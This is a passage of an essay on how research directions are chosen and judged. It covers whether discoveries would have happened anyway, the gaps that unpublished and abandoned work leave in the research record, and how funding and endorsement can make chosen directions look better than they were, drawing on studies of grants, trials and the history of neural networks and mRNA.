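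Clancy finds the same tendency in data on scientists and patents. Among the scientists Hagstrom studied, those who were cited more heavily were more likely to have been beaten to a result, even after he allowed for how much they published. More valuable patents were more likely to block a later application.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that nine in ten discoveries are ordinary and have a 1 per cent chance of being rediscovered each year, while the tenth is important and has a 20 per cent chance. If every discovery instead had the average chance of 2.9 per cent, 56 per cent would still be unrepeated after 20 years. With the uneven chances, 74 per cent would be unrepeated, including 82 per cent of the ordinary discoveries but only about 1 per cent of the important ones. A historian of famous discoveries would therefore find that almost all of them had been made more than once, compared with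 about a quarter of the discoveries in a random sample of papers.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, try to show directly that breakthroughs come in multiples. They use the disruption index, which measures whether later papers cite a new paper instead of the work it built on:

D = (F − B) ÷ (F + B + R)

Here F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. A paper with F = 60, B = 10 and R = 30 scores 0.5. Li and colleagues took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and treated papers as versions of one breakthrough if they shared the same most-cited reference. For example, Church and Turing both built on Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s and worked out what a procedure can compute, Church with a formal calculus and Turing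 with an imaginary machine.

Li and colleagues' evidence of duplication is weak. They support their method by showing that a disruptive paper and its most-cited reference share a field 62 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent by chance. But they divide all of science into only 292 fields, and two papers in the same field, such as molecular biology, can contain different discoveries. They also report 624 multiple breakthroughs. If these all came from the 12,564 papers and involved two or three papers each, only about 10 to 15 per cent of those papers shared their breakthrough with another paper. That is well above the rate for ordinary papers, but it doesn't support the claim that breakthroughs are usually multiple.

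The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, scores 0.03 on the disruption index, so the cut-off of 0.2 would exclude it. Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026), in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index*, consider it unclear whether the index measures what its users claim, and plan to ask immunologists which papers they think were revolutionary. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2026), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, replace the index with a measure that uses a neural network to position papers relative to each other according to how later work cites them. The new measure reliably picks out Nobel Prize-winning papers. It also makes simultaneous breakthroughs easier to find, because it can identify "twins", meaning papers with a similar influence on later work. But finding some twins doesn't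 show how many breakthroughs lacked one.

So differences in importance probably explain much of the gap, as long as people can see the importance beforehand. Clancy concludes that the discoveries most at risk of being missed are those that turn out to matter but didn't look important, because few people are looking for them. This is a problem for anyone who rewards persuasive arguments, because an agenda whose importance is easy to explain to a judge is also easy to explain to rival laboratories, and those rivals would have produced some of its apparent value anyway.

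Still, a discovery can have little effect even when nobody else was about to make it. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, when nobody else seems to have been close to them. Biologists took little notice until several botanists rediscovered the laws around 1900, so Mendel's work may have changed very little despite being more than thirty years early.

A laboratory also cannot rely on researchers to judge how crowded their field is. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely they were to lose a race after finishing a very promising project. The average answer was 27 per cent, more than three times the rate of 8.1 per cent in the most comparable data. In a debate over whether rivals would have made a discovery anyway, a list of the teams working on it would be better evidence than researchers' estimates of the competition.

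### When scientists lost touch with each other

Wars have occasionally split scientists into separate communities, which is about the closest history comes to showing how the same research would go without a particular group of people. Clancy discusses work by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger on the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and conferences between the two sides largely stopped. The share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85 per cent.

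Iaria and colleagues translated paper titles into English and measured their similarity. Before 1914, American papers resembled those from the future Central Powers about as much as they resembled other American papers. During the war, this similarity fell every year. It stopped falling once journals began to circulate again, but the topics didn't fully converge.

The two sides' research diverged, which we wouldn't expect if anyone with the right training would have made the same discoveries. But titles show what scientists were studying rather than what they found, and the war itself gave each side different problems to work on. Four years is also too short to show whether one side would eventually have reached the other's results.

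The Cold War lasted much longer. Borjas and Doran, whose study Clancy also describes, looked at how Soviet and American mathematics had diverged. Andrei Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that worked on probability for decades, and his student Vladimir Arnold founded a new branch of geometry, symplectic topology. American mathematicians did far less in these areas than the size of their profession would suggest. After the border opened, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had failed to solve for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and found that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. American citations to Soviet papers rose sharply.

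A gap of decades is roughly what we would expect if rediscovery were rare. However, if isolation had kept most Soviet results from the Americans, sudden access to them should have transformed American mathematics. Borjas and Doran found no clear sign of this in the number of papers or the citations to them. The most important results may have reached the Americans earlier, or the Americans may have found them independently. Clancy suggests taking the 100 most-cited Soviet papers that nobody communicated abroad and checking how many had an American counterpart. That would test whether important discoveries are replaceable much better than another list of famous simultaneous discoveries would.

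### From one discovery to a whole agenda

Even a genuine twin discovery doesn't prove that a choice made no difference, because both discoverers may have depended on the same thing. Ione stresses that constant exchange within the scientific community encourages discoveries. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) surveys fields that arrived at similar mathematics for systems near a tipping point. Six to twelve of them count as convergent, depending on how strictly independence is defined. For instance, the method used for biomedical signals owed something to a physicist's background, and the neuroscientists on the list had cited a physicist who worked on the same mathematics.

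Li and colleagues' data also count against independence. If many scientists each had a small, independent chance of making a discovery, the number of discoverers would follow a Poisson distribution, in which large groups are very rare. Li and colleagues found more large groups than this distribution predicts in Merton's list, Simonton's list, the protein data and their own set of breakthroughs. Common causes would produce this pattern, but so would a few problems being much more crowded than the rest, and we can't distinguish these explanations from the distribution alone.

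Whether someone else would have made a discovery anyway depends on which decision we are judging. For example, two laboratories might make the same discovery within a month of each other, using an instrument that one agency paid for. If either laboratory had worked on something else, the discovery would have come at most a month later. But if the agency had refused to pay for the instrument, both laboratories might have failed, and the discovery could have come decades later. The second laboratory's success is therefore not evidence that the agency's choice was unimportant.

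Lists of multiples are also a biased sample. Historians write about famous discoveries, and disputes over who came first are well documented, but there is almost no record of scientists who worked alone and gave up, and none of ideas that nobody had. This makes discoveries look more inevitable than they were. On the other hand, publication discourages others from trying, which hides people who would have succeeded a few years later. When the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months, rather than only once a patent was granted, the number of later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5 to 15 per cent, according to a study that Clancy cites.

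Outsiders should also normally take longer to complete a whole research agenda than to make any one of its discoveries. Suppose an agenda consists of ten findings, and outsiders have a 10 per cent chance each year of making each one. Any one finding would take them ten years on average. All ten would take about 28 years if they could be pursued at the same time, and 100 years if each depended on the one before. A laboratory might therefore see rivals duplicate several of its findings and still have brought the whole agenda forward by decades. These estimates for the full agenda are probably too long, since early findings tend to attract more researchers.

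The Soviet mathematicians are a better guide to research agendas than the protein races are. Most of the protein projects take months or a few years and end in one answer. Americans proved individual theorems like the Soviet ones, but they didn't reproduce a school that had trained its own successors over forty years.

But people can replace an agenda without repeating any of it. Church's calculus and Turing's machine look nothing alike, and either would have given mathematicians a precise account of what a procedure can compute. Li and colleagues suggest that science would still have advanced if Church's version had become the standard. A funder who only wants a working vaccine or a cheap battery should therefore count every other route to it, including those that share no findings with the agenda under consideration. Rates based on identical discoveries omit those routes, so they can make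 an agenda look harder to replace than it is.

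## What is missing from the record of past research?

People write about some research choices far more than others, which makes it harder to learn how to choose research directions by studying how earlier choices turned out. For example, lists of multiple discoveries (those made independently by more than one scientist) leave out scientists who gave up, and most other records of research have the same gap.

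Survivorship bias is the mistake of drawing conclusions only from cases that lasted long enough for us to notice them. Jerker Denrell explained it to his students at Stanford's business school by pointing out that all successful executives brush their teeth, yet nobody thinks toothbrushing explains their success (Krakovsky, 2004). He had become interested in the problem at a seminar where the speaker praised serial entrepreneurs for persisting after early failures and winning over sceptics. It struck Denrell that failing spectacularly takes the same qualities. In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, he argues that organisations form false beliefs in this way because the other organisations they can observe are mostly survivors.

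A rejected research direction has no result to recover, unlike a bankrupt company, whose result a patient historian might still find. Statisticians use the term "selective labels" for data in which outcomes exist only for the options that somebody chose.

### Options that never had an outcome

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and no one learns whether he would have come back to court unless she releases him. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives a similar example from lending, in which a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

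Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals and accepts 23, of which 7 succeed. Any number of the 77 refused proposals might also have succeeded, so the total number of good proposals is somewhere between 7 and 84. Another ten years of the same kind of record wouldn't narrow this range as a percentage of proposals.

Statisticians usually correct for this by giving extra weight to accepted cases that resemble the rejected ones. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) warn that such methods often fail even if the data include everything the decision-makers knew. If reviewers reject every proposal of a certain kind, there are no similar accepted proposals to weight. De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest using cases where experts consistently agree, which in research would mean treating unanimously rejected proposals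 as failures.

Another approach compares decision-makers who differ in leniency. Suppose one judge releases 90 per cent of defendants and another, with similar cases, releases 80 per cent. Researchers can take the defendants the lenient judge released, remove those a model rates riskiest until only 80 per cent of that judge's defendants remain free, and compare how many miss their court date under each set of decisions. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls this contraction. Researchers could use a generous funder's portfolio in the same way, but applicants choose where to apply, so two funders rarely see similar proposals. The method also can't reveal anything about proposals that even the generous funder refused. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) extends the idea but concedes that the assumptions needed for an exact answer are too strong.

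### Experiments that nobody wrote up

Plenty of research produces results that outsiders never see. Measuring how much requires a list of studies compiled before the results came in. A programme funded by the US National Science Foundation has such a list, because it archives every survey experiment it runs for researchers whose proposals pass peer review. *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) traced 221 of these experiments from 2002 to 2012, partly by emailing the researchers to ask what had happened.

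| Result | Share of experiments | Share of these published |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (the data supported most or all hypotheses) | 41% | about 60% |
| Mixed | 37% | about 50% |
| Null (the data failed to support most or all hypotheses) | 22% | 20% |

The programme required samples large enough to detect an effect, so small sample sizes alone don't explain the null results. The researchers never wrote up 65 per cent of these results. Once they had written up a study, its result made no significant difference to whether it was published, so journals weren't obviously to blame for the missing results.

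Twenty-six researchers explained why they had not written a paper. Fifteen thought that a null result had no chance of publication, and nine had put other projects first. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller samples of people who were easy to recruit. Anyone reading the literature would find those two papers but not the larger studies that had failed.

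Selective labels affect even this archive. The programme had accepted 22.9 per cent of proposals since 2010, and it doesn't make proposals public. Outsiders can't see which questions the other three-quarters were meant to answer, let alone what the research would have found.

Some journals now accept a study for publication before anyone knows its result, in a format called a registered report. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a comparison in psychology in which 96 per cent of standard papers reported positive results but only 44 per cent of registered reports did. Researchers may prefer the format for hypotheses they already doubt, so publication bias may not explain the whole difference. Lee also cites a review of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids. Ninety-three per cent of them claimed to beat the standard methods, and 79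 per cent of those claims rested on comparisons with weak versions of those methods.

### Trials and drugs that stopped

Medicine keeps better records than most fields, because researchers have to register most clinical trials before the first patient joins. Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues (2025), in *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, followed 347 trials that ethics committees in four countries had approved in 2016. Eight and a half years later, 20.5 per cent had no public results. Among the 108 trials that investigators had stopped early, the figure was about 31 per cent, compared with about 15 per cent of the rest.

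Whether a stopped trial has public results seems to depend a lot on why the sponsor stopped it. Sponsors had ended 12 trials because the treatment looked unlikely to work, and all 12 had public results. They had ended 13 for organisational or strategic reasons, and seven of those had none. A strategic decision to stop is the closest thing in these data to dropping a research direction. However, the numbers are small, and all 12 trials in the first group were run by companies, which report more reliably than universities and hospitals.

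Cancer drugs show a similar pattern at an earlier stage. Lucassen, Schutte and colleagues (2026), in *The insufficient publication of early-phase clinical trials in oncology*, found no full report for 11 per cent of early trials of drugs that European regulators later approved, compared with 39 per cent for drugs whose developers gave up. Published reports on the abandoned drugs appeared a median of 693 days after the trial closed, compared with 109 days for the approved ones. The true gap is probably wider, because the search relied on registries and companies don't have to register the earliest trials.

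Readers of cancer journals can still tell that most new drugs fail. About 5 per cent of early cancer trials lead to a successful drug. If the publication rates above held for all such trials, then out of every 100 trials, readers would see about 4.5 of the five successes and 58 of the 95 failures. The apparent success rate would be 7 per cent, close to the actual 5 per cent. But readers would miss the details of the other 37 failures, including any warning that would have kept someone else from repeating them.

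Registries also often don't record why work stopped. *Analysis of the discontinuation and nonpublication of neurooncological randomized clinical trials* counted 57 discontinued trials, and the registry listed a reason for only 24 of them. Searching for papers and emailing investigators raised that number to 27.

Most fields have no registry of studies, so nobody can say what percentage of abandoned work goes unrecorded. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of battery research, where several groups may have tested the same family of materials and set it aside without any of them publishing a negative result.

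### Directions that came back

We know about some abandoned directions because somebody later took them up again and succeeded, as happened with neural networks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what simple networks could compute, and the accepted story became that progress was impossible and the field had to abandon the approach. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that this story owed much to the success of a rival approach, symbolic AI, which had by then acquired money, institutions and authority. Researchers at the time could reasonably read the proofs in more than one way. After neural networks revived in the late 1980s, people rewrote the official history, so someone asking why the field had dropped them would have received a different answer in 1995 than in 1975.

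Messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making proteins, is a more recent example. In the 1980s, biologists learned to make it without cells, and some hoped to use it in vaccines. But it was unstable and hard to deliver, and it caused inflammation (Nobel Assembly, 2023). According to a history excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, nearly every vaccine company that considered mRNA in the 1990s and most of the 2000s put its money elsewhere. *How mRNA Technology Could Change the World* reports that the biochemist Katalin Karikó kept working on it without government grants and that her university demoted her. mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 became widely available from December 2020, and Karikó shared a Nobel Prize in 2023. A model trained in 1995 that counted refusals to fund research as failures would have learned that mRNA vaccines don't work.

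It isn't clear that the companies decided badly. The Institute for Progress notes that vaccines had low margins and unpredictable demand, so mRNA was an unattractive investment even for a company that expected it to work. The argument over mRNA continues. Nautilus' *A Brief History of mRNA Vaccines* (2025) reports that the US health secretary cancelled hundreds of millions of dollars of mRNA vaccine research in August 2025.

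These stories are also subject to survivorship bias, so they are weak evidence that institutions give up too early, though people often tell them to suggest it. Suppose that researchers have abandoned 1,000 directions and that historians know of five successful revivals. Perhaps ten of the 1,000 were worth continuing and people eventually found half of them, or perhaps 400 were and people found one in 80. Historians would know of five revivals in either case. From those five, we can infer that at least 0.5 per cent of the abandoned directions could eventually have worked, but we learn almost nothing about the upper limit. Failed revivals would help to set one, but few people write about them.

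Even that 0.5 per cent isn't the rate of bad decisions, because a laboratory may have been right to drop a direction and come back to it later. The direction might be hopeless when the laboratory drops it and promising 20 years later, once someone has built faster computers or found a way to deliver the molecule.

### How persistence comes to look like a cause

A made-up example shows how the record can reverse a lesson. Suppose 1,000 teams run into serious trouble with a project. 500 of them persist, and 50 of those eventually succeed. The other 500 drop the project and start a new one, and 75 of those succeed with the new project.

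| | Teams that persist | Teams that switch |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 500 | 500 |
| Eventual successes | 50 | 75 |
| Published accounts of the troubled project | 50 | 0 |

Switching is the better policy, with a success rate of 15 per cent against 10 per cent for persisting. But suppose people write about a troubled project only if it eventually works, so the teams that switched publish their new results without mentioning what they gave up. A reader who looks for every project that ran into trouble will then find 50 accounts, all of teams that persisted and succeeded.

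Publishing some of the failures would help only partly. If the persistent teams published 60 per cent of their successes and 20 per cent of their failures, about the rates Franco and colleagues found for strong and null results, readers would see 30 successes and 90 failures. Persistence would then appear to work 25 per cent of the time. A reader who knew the publication rates could recover the original 50 successes (30 ÷ 0.6) and 450 failures (90 ÷ 0.2), and so the true success rate of 10 per cent. But that reader still couldn't tell whether switching was better, because nobody recorded which teams had switched.

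Risk-taking can look like a cause of success for a similar reason. According to Krakovsky, Denrell thinks firms with risky strategies probably do either very well or very badly, while cautious firms end up in the middle. Anyone who studies only the top performers will therefore find mostly risk-takers.

### What a model can learn from published papers

A dataset that pairs published papers compares only projects that somebody finished and thought worth publishing. A model trained on such pairs might learn which of two publishable projects will attract more attention. But the training data includes no projects that a team was right to stop and no good proposals that reviewers rejected.

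A model trained on published papers may also miss what determines whether a project leads to a paper at all. If impossible projects never do, then every project in the dataset was possible, and feasibility never distinguishes the better paper from the worse one. A model trained to pick the better paper therefore gets no training signal that feasibility matters. If a laboratory then uses it to choose between an exciting but impossible agenda and a dull but possible one, it may well choose the exciting one.

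AI systems trained to debate research directions would draw on the same literature. Alice, arguing for a long shot, can cite neural networks and mRNA, with names and dates. Bob would like to cite long shots that failed, but most of the teams behind them never published anything. The judge could conclude that long shots succeed more often than they do, even if both debaters are honest and the judge checks every citation.

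It is less certain how strongly the literature biases today's models. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) defines a "null result gap" as the share of hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or survive replication. In psychology this is roughly 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan treats the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and a failed replication doesn't prove a hypothesis false. Chauhan also estimates that an AI system which searches the literature, summarises it and grades its own ideas would amplify the bias about 2.2 times, but reaches that figure by multiplying three assumed numbers. The paper's example of ego depletion, the theory that self-control runs down with use, is more convincing. A system that found only the early papers would get a coherent body of positive results and might propose similar studies, although a large study across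 many laboratories found little support for the effect in 2016.

Lee proposes, but hasn't run, a direct test that would give models the starting details of several hundred completed clinical trials, hide the results, and check whether the models predict too many successes. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* cites an experiment in which language models in simulated research could extend known results but consistently failed to detect anomalies that should have led them to abandon a hypothesis. This fits the idea that training data rarely includes accounts of people giving up, but it doesn't show that the lack of such accounts is the cause.

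### Better records

Recorded failures seem to teach models something. *Scaling Science* (2026) describes a model trained on past chemical reactions, including failed ones. The conditions the model recommended worked 89 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for conditions that human experts chose. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction* (Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues, 2025), a model given ordinary training on only 22 successful reactions of a certain kind reached 55 per cent accuracy. Reinforcement learning that also used 748 failed reactions raised this to 59 per cent. But ordinary training on 220 successes reached 68 per cent, so the extra successes helped much more than the failures. A failed reaction is also easier to interpret than a failed research agenda, which may have failed because the idea was wrong or because the money ran out.

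Registries help up to a point. Speich and colleagues report that the share of trials with public results rose from 59 per cent for those approved in the early 2000s to 82 per cent for those approved in 2012, but was about 80 per cent for those approved in 2016. A registry of research agendas would at least let historians count the agendas people started. The Protein Data Bank shows that a field can keep a record made before publication, although teams upload only the structures they have finished.

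Recording why work stopped would take little effort. *Reflections on Traceability for Visualization Research* (2026) describes how its team tried to use language software to find promising starting points in a large collection of notes, decided that the suggestions didn't help, and kept a record of the attempt and the reason for abandoning it. A note written at the time can't be influenced by how things turned out, so it would be better evidence than later accounts of the history of neural networks. Lee suggests sorting failures into flawed methods, sound experiments with a negative answer, and cases where nobody can tell which. An archive of agendas would also need a category for work that stopped for reasons unrelated to its merits. Otherwise, a model would learn that a drug doesn't work when its development stopped only because of a company merger.

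Archived proposals, including the rejected ones, would show which options the decision-makers had. Researchers could then check whether anyone else pursued a rejected idea and what resulted. But teams that find money elsewhere probably have better ideas or better connections than those that don't, so their results wouldn't be typical of rejected proposals. Applicants may also object to strangers reading their unfunded ideas, and Lee admits to having no answer to the problems of intellectual property, competition and extra work.

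These records contain no outcomes for directions that nobody tried. Learning those outcomes requires pursuing a few of the rejected directions, ideally chosen at random. Kanke's AI experiments were small enough for an agent to attempt every proposal, including the ones ranked last. Testing one rejected agenda that needs thirty people for five years would take 150 person-years of work that the laboratory's own experts had advised against.

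## Do endorsed directions succeed because they were endorsed?

Sometimes a rejected direction does produce a result, because somebody pursues it on a smaller budget. Comparing that result with the chosen direction's still says little about the judgement of whoever chose, because the choice changed what each direction had to work with. A self-fulfilling evaluation is one that comes true because the endorsed option receives the resources to succeed. In research it might happen as follows:

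1. A funder or the head of a laboratory endorses a direction.
2. The direction receives money, which pays for staff and equipment.
3. Good researchers who could have worked on several things join it, because that is where the jobs are.
4. More people write about it, build tools for it and fix its early problems.
5. It succeeds more often than it otherwise would have.
6. Observers take the success as proof of the endorser's judgement and give the next endorsement more weight.

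*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) describes steps 4 and 5 in machine learning. Once a class of models becomes fashionable, researchers do more follow-up work on it, adapt it to more settings and tune it more carefully, so its results improve. People then conclude that it was better all along.

A funder's interest in a field can affect which proposals it receives, before it chooses between them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reports that the interest it shows in a cause, including its willingness to pay, largely determines which opportunities it finds there. A funder may therefore see the most promising proposals in the fields it already favours.

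### A judge who picks at random

Suppose that every direction succeeds with probability 0.5 if it gets funding and 0.2 if it doesn't. A judge picks 50 directions out of 100 at random, and only those get funding. On average, 25 of the funded directions succeed, and so do 10 of the others. The judge's picks have a success rate of 50 per cent, against 20 per cent for the rest, only because they were funded.

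Now suppose directions do differ. Half are strong and succeed with probability 0.6 if funded and 0.3 if not. The other half are weak and succeed with probability 0.4 if funded and 0.1 if not.

| Which 50 directions the judge funds | Success rate with funding | Success rate without funding | Successes out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong ones | 60% | 10% | 35 |
| A random half | 50% | 20% | 35 |
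| The weak ones | 40% | 30% | 35 |

Funded directions can succeed more often than unfunded ones even if the judge always picks the worse half. Funding adds 30 points to the gap in success rates in every row. The judge's selection adds 20 points in the first row, has no effect in the second and subtracts 20 in the third, but somebody who sees only the gap can't separate the two effects.

All three judges also produce the same number of successes, because funding raises any direction's chance of success by 30 percentage points. The first judge can identify the directions most likely to succeed, but this doesn't increase the total. To do better, a judge has to find the directions where funding raises the chance of success most. Suppose that funding raises half of the directions from 0.50 to 0.55 and the other half from 0.05 to 0.45. If a judge funds the first half, 55 per cent of funded directions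 and 5 per cent of unfunded ones succeed, for a total of 30 successes. Funding the second half produces 47.5 successes, even though funded directions then succeed less often than unfunded ones (45 per cent against 50). If successes are equally valuable, the second policy is much better.

### Just above and just below the line

Researchers can isolate the effect of an endorsement by comparing applicants who barely won a grant with applicants who barely missed it, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. Reviewers can't reliably tell the 20th-best proposal from the 21st, so if the funding cutoff falls between them, chance more or less decides who gets the money.

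The Matthew effect, which Robert Merton described in 1968, is the tendency of past success to bring further success, so that the careers of two equally talented scientists diverge after one of them wins an award. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied it using a Dutch grant of €250,000 for scientists who had recently finished a doctorate. They compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers in each competition. Over the next eight years, the winners collected more than twice as much research funding as the losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the first grant. The winners were also more likely to become full professors (28 per cent against 19).

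Part of the gap arose because the losers stopped trying. Of the narrow winners, 59 per cent applied for the next grant up and 26 per cent won it. Of the narrow losers, 40 per cent applied and 10 per cent won. That is a success rate per applicant of about 44 per cent against 25. If the losers had applied as often as the winners did and kept their own success rate, about 15 per cent would have won, so lower participation explains perhaps a third of the gap. (It explains about half if the extra applicants would have done as well as the winners.)

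Bol and colleagues found no jump in publications or citations at the funding cutoff, so the grant had no visible effect on the research. But applicants just above the cutoff won more further grants and professorships, which other committees award, than those just below it. A funder that judged its choices by its grantees' later careers would conclude that it had chosen well, when near the cutoff it would mostly be measuring its own influence.

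A larger grant doesn't seem to lead to many more papers either. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) applied the same kind of design to research grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They found that scientists who won about $1.7 million published just one more paper in five years than they would have without it, according to *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026). They explained that scientists who are turned down for an NIH grant often find the money somewhere else.

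*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 junior scientists who narrowly won a major NIH grant, worth $1.3 million on average, with 623 who narrowly missed one. The two groups looked similar beforehand, and those who stayed in the NIH system published about the same number of papers over the next ten years. But in the first five years, 16.1 per cent of the papers by those who missed the grant were among the most-cited 5 per cent in their field and year, compared with 13.3 per cent for those who won it.

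A near miss raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system within ten years by about 12.6 percentage points, so the near-miss applicants who remained may have done better because the weaker scientists had left. To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues removed winners with few highly cited papers and many ordinary ones until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-miss applicants still did better, so the departures probably don't explain the whole difference. Failure may also have taught them something or made them work harder.

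These studies disagree less than they seem to. None of them found that winning led to many more papers, and the two that disagree about citations counted different people. Bol and colleagues followed everyone who had applied, while Wang and colleagues' main comparison covers only scientists who later sought or received NIH money. Wang and colleagues found that the losers' papers were 21 per cent more likely to be highly cited, but roughly 11 per cent fewer of the losers were still active in the year after the decision. If those who left wrote no more highly cited papers, the losers' lead in highly cited papers per original applicant falls below 10 per cent. The setback therefore looks much less beneficial across all applicants, which is the group that matters to a funder.

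The results on later funding differ partly because the countries' funding systems differ. The Dutch programme was the main source of money for young scientists there, and the gap between winners and losers kept growing. In the United States, the losers who stayed received only $0.29 million less from the NIH than the winners over five years, and after that the gap closed. The American studies therefore compare well-funded scientists with somewhat better-funded ones. They don't show what happens to work that gets no money, which matters for an agenda that needs thirty people and a large computing cluster, because it can't easily find another backer.

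The newest evidence resembles the Dutch result. Stavropoulou and Viney studied 814 early-career applicants who had reached the final round at Britain's Medical Research Council, half of whom won funding. The winners later brought in considerably more research income but had no more publications or citations overall. Women who won were cited more than women who lost, but men showed no such difference. The study weighted applicants so that winners and losers matched on age, past income, publications and other recorded characteristics, instead of using a funding line. This weighting can't correct for something that only the reviewers noticed.

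*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a research world in which language models play the scientists, reviewers and funders. Unlike in the Dutch study, a narrow early win brought no detectable advantage over the following three years. But three years is short, and even the Dutch gap was only about €40,000 after four years. Resources still became concentrated in the simulation, so an unequal distribution of grants doesn't by itself prove a Matthew effect.

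There is also good evidence that reviewers have some ability to identify stronger work. Bol and colleagues found that applicants whom reviewers ranked higher were cited more, both before and after the competition. *Project Selection in NIH* compares projects that qualified for funding in the ordinary way with projects that the agency would have turned down without US stimulus money. The first group produced more papers, with more impact. Both groups had funding, so funding alone can't explain the difference. However, observable features of the projects and teams accounted for most of the difference, and a team's strong record may partly result from an earlier grant.

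### Leading scientists and available machines

A grant to one scientist is a small endorsement, but when an eminent scientist backs a direction, that can influence everyone else in the field, including people who might have tried something different.

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, compared the subfields of 452 leading life scientists who died while still active between 1975 and 2003 with similar subfields whose leading scientist had survived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published 20.7 per cent less in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. The increase amounted to more papers than the decrease, because the collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the total. The additional papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

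Most of the newcomers came from outside the subfield. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had used their influence over grants or journals to keep them out. Outsiders seem instead to have been reluctant to challenge a leader. But fewer outsiders entered when the dead scientist's close collaborators controlled funding or publication.

This complicates the random-judge example, which treated the 20 per cent success rate of unfunded directions as fixed. That rate might have been 30 per cent if endorsement hadn't drawn people to the funded directions. Part of the gap between chosen and rejected directions would then come from harm to the rejected ones. A scientist's death doesn't isolate the effect of endorsement, because it also removes their ideas and labour.

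A research direction can sometimes succeed without anyone endorsing it. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is neural networks. Olazaran attributed their decline to the money and authority behind symbolic AI, and Hooker adds that hardware also held them back. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the huge numbers of simple multiplications that a network needs. Symbolic AI, meanwhile, worked well in LISP and Prolog, the programming languages AI students were expected to learn.

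In the 2000s, researchers began to train neural networks on graphics chips, which were developed for video games and suited the networks because they perform many simple operations at once. Hooker cites a 2012 project that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. Comparing the results of the two research approaches in 1990 would have shown only how well each ran on the computers of the time.

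The advantage tends to grow, because companies design new chips for ideas that have already succeeded. Hooker put the cost of a new chip at $30 million to $80 million and two to three years of work, and the investment pays off only if people still want that kind of computation several years later. Her example is capsule networks, an attempt to fix known weaknesses in how networks process images. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on specialised AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware tuned for transformers could likewise lead language-model researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion. It also notes that concentrating on whatever runs well today speeds up progress.

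A laboratory that needs results in two years may be right to pick the idea that suits its computers. The idea's success shows that the choice was sensible under those conditions, but not that the idea would have beaten a rival idea if chips had suited both equally well. Hooker concedes that it is hard to say whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

### Predictions that change what they predict

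Computer scientists have a formal account of this problem. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study models whose predictions influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed source. Here, using a model with settings θ produces its own distribution of data, D(θ). The performative risk of the model is its average error on that data:

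PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), where Z comes from D(θ)

The function ℓ measures the error on one case, Z. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk when each is judged on the data that it would itself produce. A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that this model has produced. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that nobody can refute a stable model's optimality by looking at the data the model produces.

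The earlier example shows the difference. Suppose a model forecasts a direction's chance of success, and a laboratory funds the direction if the forecast is at least 0.4. The chance of success is 0.5 with funding and 0.2 without it. If the model forecasts 0.5, the laboratory funds the direction and the forecast is correct, but if the model forecasts 0.2, the laboratory doesn't fund it and the forecast is also correct. Both forecasts are stable, and data gathered under one of them, however much there is, wouldn't show that the other would also have been correct.

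Only one of them is optimal. If we measure error by the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), then a correct forecast of p has an average error of p(1 − p):

Forecast of 0.5: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Forecast of 0.2: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

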